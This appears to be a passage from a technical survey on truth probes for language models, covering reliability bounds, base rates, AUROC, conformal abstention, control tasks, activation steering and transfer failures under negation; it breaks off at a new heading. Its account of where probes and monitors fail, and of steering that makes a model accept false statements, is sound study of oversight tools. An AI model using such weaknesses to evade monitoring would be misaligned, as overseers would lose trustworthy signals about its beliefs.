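### From test results to α and β

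Bob's algorithm errs because of a random toss, but a linear probe always gives the same answer for the same activation. Let φ be "the sentence the network has just read is true", and let the situations be all the sentences it might read. In each situation the probability of a "Yes" is either 0 or 1. So if the probe fails to say "Yes" to even one true sentence, α is 0, and if it says "Yes" to even one false sentence, β is 1. A probe that makes one error of each kind in a million sentences is therefore only (0, 1)-reliable, the same as a probe that is always wrong.

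Reported error rates rest on a different assumption, that the test sentence is drawn at random. The draw replaces Bob's toss, and the hypotheses become "the sentence drawn is true" and "the sentence drawn is false". The hit rate, the share of true sentences that get a "Yes", replaces α, and the false-alarm rate, the share of false sentences that get a "Yes", replaces β. With rates of 0.95 and 0.01, a "Yes" gives φ a weight of 0.95/0.96, or about 0.99, and a "No" gives it a weight of 0.05/1.04, or about 0.05.

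These rates are averages over the distribution that the test sentences came from, and they hold only for that distribution. Rabin's test, by contrast, has an error bound for each number, so the probability that ten independent runs on the same composite number all return "Yes" is at most 1 in 1,024. Running a probe ten times on the same activation adds no information, because it returns the same answer each time. Rephrasing the sentence may help, but only if the probe's errors on the two versions are at least partly independent.

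The test set is also finite, so a probe that raises no false alarms on 100 false sentences could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%, by the usual 95% confidence bound. With a hit rate of 0.95, the weight of a "Yes" would then be about 0.97 instead of 1.

### Base rates

A weight of 0.99 does not mean a 99% chance that the sentence is true. That chance also depends on the prior probability π. Halpern and Pucella give the conversion:

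posterior probability = wπ / [wπ + (1 − w)(1 − π)].

Suppose the probe with rates of 0.95 and 0.01 monitors a stream in which one statement in 1,000 is true. Out of 100,000 statements, 100 are true, and the probe returns "Yes" to 95 of them. It also returns "Yes" to 999 of the 99,900 false ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 "Yes" answers are correct, so the posterior is about 0.087. A "Yes" from this probe is more likely to be right than wrong only if the prior exceeds 1 in 96.

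Halpern and Pucella give a more extreme example in *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*. Someone picks a coin at random from a barrel that holds a billion fair coins and one double-headed coin, then tosses it 20 times and gets 20 heads. The weight of evidence for the double-headed coin is above 0.999999, but the chance that the coin is double-headed is only about 1 in 1,000.

An overseer often has no trustworthy prior, but can run the calculation in reverse to find what prior they would have to accept before acting. For example, a "Yes" from a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable algorithm gives a posterior of at least 0.9 if the prior is at least 0.01. An overseer who thinks φ is less likely than that needs a better algorithm or further evidence.

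### What an AUROC leaves out

Two probes with the same AUROC can have very different error rates at the cut-off an overseer uses. Suppose probe A scores 60% of the true statements above every false one and ranks the other 40% at random among the false ones. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Probe B scores every true statement above 80% of the false ones and below the remaining 20%, so its AUROC is also 0.8. At a cut-off that accepts no false statements, probe A accepts 60% of the true ones and probe B accepts none.

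*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a milder case. On one dataset, a monitor that combined a language model's activations with observable features had an AUROC of 0.957, but with a cut-off certified to keep false alarms below 5%, it caught only 64% of the cases it was meant to catch.

AUROC also does not depend on the base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, estimates that when a tool has an AUROC of about 0.70, roughly 70% of its "high-risk" flags are correct if half the people are positive cases, but only about 10% are correct if 3% of the people are.

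The mix of negative cases also matters, so a false-alarm rate means little unless we know which negatives it came from. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector that flags AI agents taken over by attackers and has an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of runs were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. That share was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary ones, and 3.9% when all of them were deliberately difficult.

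### Distribution shift as a larger set of situations

The robot example can also model distribution shift. Suppose the probe has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 on familiar sentences, but rates of 0.60 and 0.30 on a new group, and the overseer doesn't know which group a sentence belongs to. Adding the new group enlarges the set of situations, so the guaranteed hit rate falls to 0.60 and the guaranteed ceiling on false alarms rises to 0.30. A "Yes" now has a guaranteed weight of 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the guaranteed posterior is only about 1 in 500.

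An overseer who can recognise the new group can use separate error rates for each group. This makes precise the earlier point that having an algorithm includes knowing when to use it.

Combining the lowest hit rate with the highest false-alarm rate can be too pessimistic. Suppose scores run low in one group, with a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, and high in another, with rates of 0.98 and 0.30. The worst rates are again 0.60 and 0.30, but no group has both. The weight of a "Yes" is about 0.98 in the first group and 0.77 in the second, so the overseer can rely on 0.77 instead of 0.67, as long as the true and false sentences being compared come from the same group. Halpern and Pucella, in *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*, call such rates correlated. Their example is a robot whose sensor came from one of two factories, one of which makes better sensors. Every reading comes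 from the same sensor, so it makes no sense to combine one factory's hit rate with the other's false-alarm rate.

They also warn against splitting a hypothesis into cases and adding up the weights. Suppose a coin belongs to either Alice or Bob. Bob's coin is fair, while Alice's is either double-headed or lands heads three times in four. If the coin lands heads and we treat these as three hypotheses, Alice's two possible coins get weights of 4/9 and 3/9, and Bob's gets 2/9. Adding Alice's two weights gives 7/9. That is too high, because she would get only 2/3 if her coin were certainly double-headed, and the possibility that it lands heads less often can't strengthen the case for her. The right answer is a range, from 3/5 to 2/3. An overseer who divided true sentences by subject and added the weights would make the same mistake.

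The analyst chooses how much shift to allow for, as with implicit knowledge. If the analyst admits every sentence anyone could write and treats each as its own group, every rate becomes 0 or 1 again, and the guarantee disappears. A later section covers measured failures under shift, which indicate how large the set of situations should realistically be.

### Answering "?" and conformal guarantees

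A probe can reduce its errors by returning "?" more often. Suppose a higher cut-off lowers the hit rate from 0.95 to 0.80 and the false-alarm rate from 0.01 to 0.002. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the posterior after a "Yes" rises from 0.087 to about 0.29, but the probe misses a fifth of the truths instead of a twentieth.

Machine-learning researchers study this trade-off as selective prediction. A system's coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If a system that answers everything is wrong on a share e of questions, it has to abstain on at least (e − t)/(1 − t) of them to bring its selective risk down to t. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a paper on turning questions into database queries, credits this bound to Kotte. Reducing errors from 20% to 5% therefore means abstaining on at least about 16% of questions, even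 if every abstention falls on a question the system would have got wrong.

Conformal prediction uses labelled data to choose the cut-offs. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a version that works with any scoring model, however poor. For a truth probe with a tolerated error rate of 10% and 19 labelled sentences that the probe did not train on, the procedure would be:

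1. Measure how far the probe's score s is from the right label for each sentence. The distance is 1 − s for a true sentence and s for a false one.
2. Sort the 19 distances and call the 18th smallest q. (The position is 90% of 19 + 1, rounded up if necessary.)
3. For a new sentence, keep each label whose distance is at most q.

If q is 0.7, the procedure keeps the label "true" when the score is at least 0.3 and the label "false" when it is at most 0.7. A score of 0.89 leaves only "true", which we can read as "Yes", while a score of 0.6 leaves both labels, which we can read as "?". The procedure in effect sets the cut-offs at 0.7 and 0.3.

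The method keeps the right label with probability at least 90%. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 19 old sentences and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new sentence's distance is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20, and in 18 of those 20 cases it is no greater than q. The assumption holds when all 20 sentences are drawn independently from the same distribution, but it generally fails when the new sentence comes from a shifted one. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that mild violations lower the probability of keeping the right label only mildly, at least for a version of the method that weights the old data.

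The guarantee is weaker than it may seem because it counts a "?", which keeps both labels, as a success. Suppose a probe returns "?" for 80 of 100 sentences and gets 10 of the other 20 wrong. It has kept the right label for 90 of the 100 sentences, but half of its definite answers are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that limiting how often a system gives a wrong answer across all questions differs from limiting the error rate among the answers it gives. The second limit is more useful because users can see whether the system has answered.

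Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a variant that comes closer to reliability. It calibrates true and false sentences separately, so that the probe keeps the right label at least 90% of the time within each class. A false sentence therefore gets a wrong "Yes" at most 10% of the time, which gives a β of 0.1 for randomly drawn false sentences, whatever the base rate. The variant doesn't guarantee a minimum α, because the probe may still return "?" for most true sentences.

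No such method can give a useful guarantee for each individual input without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for inputs that vary continuously, as activations do, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives a similar result. A finite sample will almost surely not contain the exact input in question, so it can't rule out that this input has an unusual label. To guarantee 90% coverage for that input, a method has to keep each possible label at least 90% of the time. On a true-or-false question, it therefore keeps both labels, and answers "?", at least 80% of the time.

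Guarantees for groups are possible, but they can reduce the number of questions a model answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested cut-offs on language models' confidence in their answers to multiple-choice questions. When the mix of groups changed, a single cut-off exceeded the permitted error rate in up to 47% of trials. With separate cut-offs for each group, two of the three models had no violations in 500 trials on one benchmark, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. This method also requires specifying the groups in advance and having enough labelled examples in each, so it does not protect against a kind of input that nobody anticipated.

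Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, applied conformal prediction to truth probes on 16 language models. They included statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model could have learned about. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these as true or false, even with conformal prediction. Probes also trained on a "neither" class did substantially better.

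### Reliable about truth, not about knowledge

The definition of (α, β)-reliability mentions only whether φ is true. In one special case it still reveals something about knowledge. Suppose an algorithm uses only the agent's local state and perhaps some random tosses. It then returns "Yes" with the same probability in any two situations that share a local state. If φ were true in one of them and false in the other, that probability would have to be at least α and at most β. If α is greater than β, there can therefore be no such pair, and the agent always implicitly knows whether φ is true. (Bob's algorithm is exempt because tossing the coin gives it information from outside his state.)

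This argument needs rates that hold in every situation, but a probe's measured rates are averages. Detecting truth can also be very different from detecting what the model knows. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 true statements, of which the model knows 700, and 1,000 false ones. The probe returns "Yes" to 680 of the truths the model knows, to 270 of the 300 the model does not know, perhaps because they are worded like an encyclopaedia, and to 10 of the false statements. As a detector of truth, the probe has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, so a "Yes" has a weight of 0.99.

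If the probe is treated as a detector of what the model knows, its hit rate is 680/700, or about 0.97. But its false alarms now include the 270 truths that the model does not know, so its false-alarm rate is 280/1,300, or about 0.22. A "Yes" therefore gives "the model knows this" a weight of only about 0.82. Computing this second weight requires labels for what the model knows, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that the usual labels record what people know instead. Testing more sentences with the same kind of labels would make the first weight more precise but leave the second unknown.

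## Labelled statements and interventions: is truth readable, and does the model use it?

The most common way to test a truth probe is to fit it to part of a set of labelled statements and test it on the rest. The probe reads the model's activations at a chosen layer and token, often the final full stop. Good accuracy shows only that the information can be read from the activations, so some researchers also change the activations to see whether the model uses it.

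### An early test on six topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They generated the statements for the first five topics from tables. For example, the row for hydrogen gave the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and substituting a value from another row gave the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the remaining one, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about the topic. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe, but later researchers use otherwise the same design.

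At the best of the five layers tested, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Picking the layer by its test score biases these averages slightly upward. OPT's other layers scored between 64% and 69%. For LLaMA-2, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Azaria and Mitchell conjecture that the models' training data contained more about cities.

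Azaria and Mitchell also tested the OPT classifiers on 245 sentences that OPT had written, about half of them true. At layer 28 the AUROC was 0.76, but accuracy was only 64% with a cut-off of 0.5, because the classifiers tended to call plausible sentences true. When they used 30% of the sentences to choose a new cut-off, about 0.88, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%, so the classifiers' ranking carried over to the new sentences better than the original cut-off did.

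The classifier might instead detect how probable the model finds a sentence. Azaria and Mitchell think this unlikely, since a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are. OPT gave "Humans don't need water" a far higher probability than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", yet the classifier scored them 0.03 and 0.90. But rare words did affect the classifier. It gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" 0.99 and "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which means the same thing, 0.05.

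### Two ways to fit a direction

Most later work uses linear probes, and logistic regression is the usual way to fit them. Let hᵢ be the activation for statement i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The probe's output is pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−w·hᵢ)), and the fitting procedure looks for the weights w that minimise

−Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

A true statement adds −log pᵢ to this sum, which is close to 0 when the probe's output pᵢ is nearly 1 and grows without limit as pᵢ approaches 0. A false statement adds −log(1 − pᵢ), which is close to 0 when pᵢ is nearly 0 and grows without limit as pᵢ approaches 1. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026) first subtract the average activation from every hᵢ, so they can omit the constant b. They also penalise large weights.

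The other common method needs no fitting. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and that of the false ones, μ⁻, and uses the difference between them as the direction:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose a model represents truth along the first of two coordinates, and represents whether a statement is about Europe along the diagonal (1, 1). Four statements might then have these activations:

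| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about Europe | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, not about Europe | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, about Europe | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, not about Europe | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). This is the direction in which the model represents truth, but with a cut-off of 0 it misclassifies two of the four statements because the Europe feature interferes. Logistic regression converges on the direction (1, −1), which cancels the Europe feature and classifies all four correctly. The better classifier's direction therefore differs from the model's truth direction. To make the model treat a false statement as true, the right vector to add to the statement's activation is (2, 0). Adding (1, −1) would change the truth coordinate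 by the same amount, but would also weaken the Europe feature.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite this kind of interference as a reason to use the difference of means. When the test statements come from the same distribution as the training statements, they correct for the interference by multiplying θ by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. The covariance matrix records how the entries vary together within each class. They prove that if both classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance, and data are unlimited, the corrected direction is the one logistic regression finds.

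### Transfer between datasets

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements simple enough that the models would almost certainly know whether they were true. Their datasets use fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and cover the locations of cities, translations of Spanish words, and comparisons between numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine. Other datasets add "not" or join two statements with "and" or "or". In the cities dataset, they drew the wrong countries with the same frequencies as the right ones, so that a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

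Marks and Tegmark used patching to find which activations to probe. They gave a LLaMA-2 model a prompt asking it to label the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same prompt about Toronto. If a replacement made the model favour "TRUE" over "FALSE", that activation carried information the model was using. One group of influential activations was at the end of the statement, where the model has processed all of it, and they trained their probes there.

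In the two larger models (13 and 70 billion parameters), probes trained on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. This is stronger evidence that the probes detect truth than accuracy on held-out number comparisons would be, because number comparisons and translations share little except that some are true and some are false.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were detecting probable text. For plain statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that the 70B model assigned to the statement. For negated ones the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that detected probability would do well on the plain statements and badly on the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark trained such probes on unrelated text that ended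 in either a likely or an unlikely word, and the probes did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated. Probes trained on both plain and negated statements about cities also did well on negated statements about translations, so they must have been detecting something other than probability.

That could still be "commonly believed", which Marks and Tegmark acknowledge their uncontroversial statements cannot separate from "true".

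### What the wording gives away

A probe may also succeed because the words of a statement reveal its label, in which case its accuracy says little about the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this with a floor, the accuracy of an ordinary text classifier trained on the same statements without any language model. For the truth datasets, the text classifiers used only short sequences of words and letters. Garg then expresses the probe's accuracy as a share of the room above the floor:

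(probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows, which Garg sets at 1 for true-or-false statements.

The floor is near chance within most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but it is 0.99 and 0.97 for the two sets of number comparisons. For example, a statement that ends in "is larger than fifty-three" is true for 42 of the 44 other numbers in the dataset. A classifier can learn many such cues without comparing numbers, so high accuracy within these two datasets is almost no evidence that the model represents truth.

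Transfer is a better test, since wording cues learned from one dataset rarely help on another:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than and smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

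In the first two rows, the wording doesn't help distinguish true statements from false ones, yet the probes are nearly perfect. In the first row, they close (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. The text classifier saw every word of each statement but lacked what the language model had learned in training, such as what a Spanish word means.

The last row is much less favourable. A text classifier trained on "larger than" gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, because each cue it learned now points the other way. The probe on the 13B model is wrong 93% of the time, so it too must have learned something that reverses, perhaps the size of the second number. The probe on the 70B model is close to guessing. Neither can be tracking truth, although both would have looked excellent on held-out statements of the original type. Training on both kinds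 of comparison removes the reversing cue, and it is the probes trained this way that transfer to Spanish. (The third row concerns negation, which belongs with the failures under distribution shift in the next section.)

Floors are estimates, and a better text classifier might raise them. They can also change how we read other well-known results. In Othello, Garg found that knowing which player placed the disc on a square, ignoring all later captures, predicted the square's state 80% of the time. A linear probe for "black", "white" or "empty" reached only 74%. But when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, a linear probe reached 99% against a floor of 81%. The network does track captures, but relative to the player about to move, which the first set of labels hides. Published probes for a chatbot user's age, gender, education and social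 class were 94% to 98% accurate, but a text classifier did at least as well, because the role-played users in the conversations gave these attributes away.

### Control tasks

The earlier worry that some direction will fit any small set of labels applies to real datasets. LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096 activation entries per layer, while Marks and Tegmark's dataset of negated translations has 354 statements. Testing on held-out statements stops a probe from benefiting from memorising whole sentences, but it can still benefit from memorising words that appear in both the training and test sentences.

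Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on new sentences only by learning which word has which tag, since there is no grammatical pattern to find. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity:

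| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second memorises so well that its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

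Azaria and Mitchell ran a simpler check by training their truth classifier on shuffled labels. It reached 62.5% accuracy on its own training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so it could not memorise all the shuffled labels. This check measures only how well the classifier can memorise whole statements. A closer match to Hewitt and Liang's test would give each country a random label and test whether the probe could predict it in new sentences about the same countries.

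*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its new kind of probe reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, only about 20 points below its accuracy on parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, this small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other results. A random tag depends only on the word it is assigned to, and activations carry information about the word, so success on the control task may depend on the activations as well as the probe.

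Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model succeed on a task. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies small networks trained on symbolic tasks, control probes for whether a count is odd or even scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, and the real probes scored almost 100%.

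High selectivity only makes it unlikely that the probe did the learning by itself. A property that merely accompanies truth in the dataset, such as being widely believed, could give the same accuracy and selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property.

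### A class for "neither"

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define three classes so that a probe can represent ignorance. A statement φ is true for the model if the model's knowledge supports φ strongly enough to reach a threshold, false if its support for the negation of φ reaches the threshold, and "neither" if both fall short. They train three linear classifiers, each separating one class from the other two, and combine the outputs into three probabilities.

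Their probe also reads every token instead of just the last. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" is neither true nor false until its final word. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that ordinary two-class probes nonetheless confidently classify words such as "the" and "city" as true or false. In training, they therefore counted only the part of the sentence that determines whether it is true, here "Latvia", as a positive example.

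Conformal prediction then keeps one or more of the three labels for each statement, or occasionally none. This fits the logic of algorithmic knowledge better than a single score does. "Neither" is itself a definite answer, because if the model knows neither φ nor its negation, the correct response to both is "No". The algorithm needs "?" only when the remaining labels disagree about the response:

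| Labels kept | Answer to φ | Answer to "not φ" |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | No |
| False | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |
| False and neither | No | ? |
| True and neither | ? | No |
| Any other combination | ? | ? |

Such a probe could in principle be both sound and complete even for a model that is often ignorant, whereas a probe that must choose between true and false could not. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the models encode "neither" as a separate signal, and that truth and falsehood are not symmetric opposites on a single axis. Treating the middle range of a single score as "neither" would therefore be a poor substitute for the third class.

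The labels are the weak point. The training examples for "neither" concern invented things, such as a drug called Alostat for a disease called candigemia. A probe could learn to recognise unfamiliar names, and then fail on a statement about a famous person whose birthplace the model never learned. The labels for the other classes still record what people know. In Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that had never encountered Bissau would have no information about whether it is true. To test the "neither" class properly, researchers would need statements about real things and separate evidence of what the model knows about them.

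### From reading to changing the activations

Even a perfect probe may read information that the rest of the network ignores. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, prove this for ReLU networks, where each unit outputs zero unless its weighted sum is positive. They show that if such a network treats two groups of inputs as having distinct features, then a weighted sum can separate the groups' activations at some layer. The reverse does not hold, because a later layer may send both groups to the same output. In the example with four statements, if the next layer multiplied the first coordinate by zero and used only the second, a probe could still read truth perfectly, but truth would have no effect on the output. (The first half of the proof assumes a strict form of influence, in which some unit is active for one group and never for the other. The second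 half does not need this.)

To test whether the model uses the direction a probe finds, Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along it. They showed the model two labelled Spanish translations and then a third for it to label. If the third was false, they added the direction to the activations at the end of the statement, and if it was true, they subtracted it. They scaled each direction so that adding it once to the average activations for false statements would give the same probe output as the average activations for true ones.

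Let D be the probability that the model answers "TRUE" minus the probability that it answers "FALSE". D⁺ is the average for true statements, D⁻ the average for false ones, and D* the average for false ones after the shift. The effect is

(D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻).

If D⁻ is −0.5, D⁺ is 0.7 and the shift raises the false statements to 0.4, the effect is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones. The formula for making true statements look false is analogous. Some of the results were:

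| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than and smaller than, logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger than and smaller than, difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
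| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities almost completely changed the model's verdicts on statements about Spanish words, so the model was using something along that direction. The difference of means usually worked better than logistic regression for changing verdicts, often by a wide margin, though both classified the translations about equally well. The four-statement example suggests that this is because a direction that cancels interference is good for reading but disturbs other features when added.

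Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make models more truthful in what they write. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, and trained a linear probe on each attention head, a component that brings information from other tokens to the current one. Most heads were near chance, but the best, in LLaMA 7B, classified answers as true or false with 83.3% accuracy. They then selected the K heads with the most accurate probes and, while the model wrote its answer, changed each selected head's output x at every token:

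x → x + ασθ.

Here θ is the head's truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of activations along it, and α sets the strength of the intervention. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

This is a practical success, but weaker evidence about truth. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a direction that made the model evasive would also score well. Li and colleagues therefore measured how informative the answers were, and found that stronger interventions made them more truthful but less helpful. Both the direction and the main test came from TruthfulQA, so the direction may represent avoiding popular misconceptions more than telling the truth. The intervention also improved results on three other benchmarks, but by less. Li and colleagues fitted a second probe at right angles to the first,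 and it still did better than chance, so no single direction contains all the information about truth that a probe can read.

How good directions for reading differ from good directions for pushing also depends on the behaviour. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better for detection and the difference of means was better for pushing. For sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's false claim, the difference of means was better for detection and logistic regression was better for pushing, which Bajwa and Poesio attribute partly to the data. Pushing also sometimes worked best at a much earlier layer than detection did, so a probe chosen for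 its accuracy may not read from the layer where the model acts on the information.

### What a successful push leaves open

The last row of the intervention results shows that a direction can change a model's true-or-false answers without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark fitted this direction to likely and unlikely text, and it classified statements worse than chance on some of the truth datasets. In the 13B model, it still moved false translations 70% of the way to true, while the direction fitted to number comparisons moved them only 26% of the way, despite classifying translations with 97% accuracy. If we judged only by the effect on the model's answers, the direction for likely text would seem the better candidate for truth.

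Marks and Tegmark suggest an explanation. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among plain Spanish translations, so a push towards "probable" has much the same effect as a push towards "true". Among negated translations the correlation is −0.89. Repeating the intervention on those would separate the two hypotheses, because a direction for probability should push the model's verdicts the wrong way. Similarly, no intervention on uncontroversial statements can rule out that the direction represents "commonly believed" rather than "true".

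A direction would also pass the test if it only made the model more inclined to write "TRUE". Marks and Tegmark reduced this risk by avoiding the late activations that directly encode the answer, but they measured only the label the model gave. A model that treated a false statement as true should also draw conclusions from it and act on them, as in Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example. These effects don't necessarily occur together. Bajwa and Poesio measured both whether a push changed the model's perception of a behaviour and whether it produced the behaviour, and the two measures sometimes disagreed outright.

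Failed interventions are no easier to interpret. If researchers delete a direction and the model's behaviour doesn't change, the model may not have been using that direction, or it may also encode the same information in other directions, as Li and colleagues' second probe suggests. *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that deleting a single direction "Is Not a Necessity Test".

In terms of algorithmic knowledge, an intervention also takes the model outside the situations that define what it implicitly knows. It may shift the activation for "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" to one that no sentence would produce. No situation would then be compatible with that activation, so there would be none in which to check whether the statement is true. The model's response shows how its later layers use the activation, but whether a probe's "Yes" is sound depends on the activations that real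 inputs produce.

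## Transfer tests: how truth probes fail when the inputs change

A transfer test trains a probe on one kind of statement and tests it on another. Marks and Tegmark's probes passed one such test when trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations. Many other probes fail, and the failures help identify what a probe detects, because a property that was only correlated with truth in the training data may not be correlated with it in the new data.

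In algorithmic knowledge terms, a probe can be sound for one set of statements and activations and unsound outside it. When a probe has a single cut-off, each of its errors is a "Yes" to something false, so one error shows that it is unsound on the new statements. Most of the tests below report AUROC, and moving the cut-off can't reverse a drop in AUROC.

### Negation

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. The classifiers were again small neural networks, not linear probes. Levinstein and Herrmann trained ten classifiers for each topic and layer and kept the best. Accuracy on topics left out of training ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 97% for capital cities.

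They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and got these accuracies:

| Test statements | Training statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Other topics | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Negated facts | Other topics | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Negated facts | All topics and negated companies | 53% | 57% | 60% |
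| Companies | Other topics | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Negated companies | Other topics | 56% | 46% | 43% |
| Negated companies | All topics and negated facts | 57% | 63% | 60% |

When the training data contained no negations, five of the six results on negated statements were worse than guessing. Adding negations from another topic helped only a little, even though the classifiers had also trained on the plain version of every test statement. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifiers probably detect some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data. The results after adding negations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the 550 negated statements about companies made up only about 3% of the training data, so a classifier could fit the data well while almost ignoring them.

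Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and therefore calls a cow on sand a camel. More varied pictures would solve that, but researchers can vary the training data for a truth probe only so far. They need statements they can label with confidence, which excludes claims such as "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". They can easily rule out the property "true and contains no negation" by adding negated statements. Ruling out "true and commonly believed" is much harder, because the statements that would separate it from truth are often the ones whose labels people dispute.

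### A second direction

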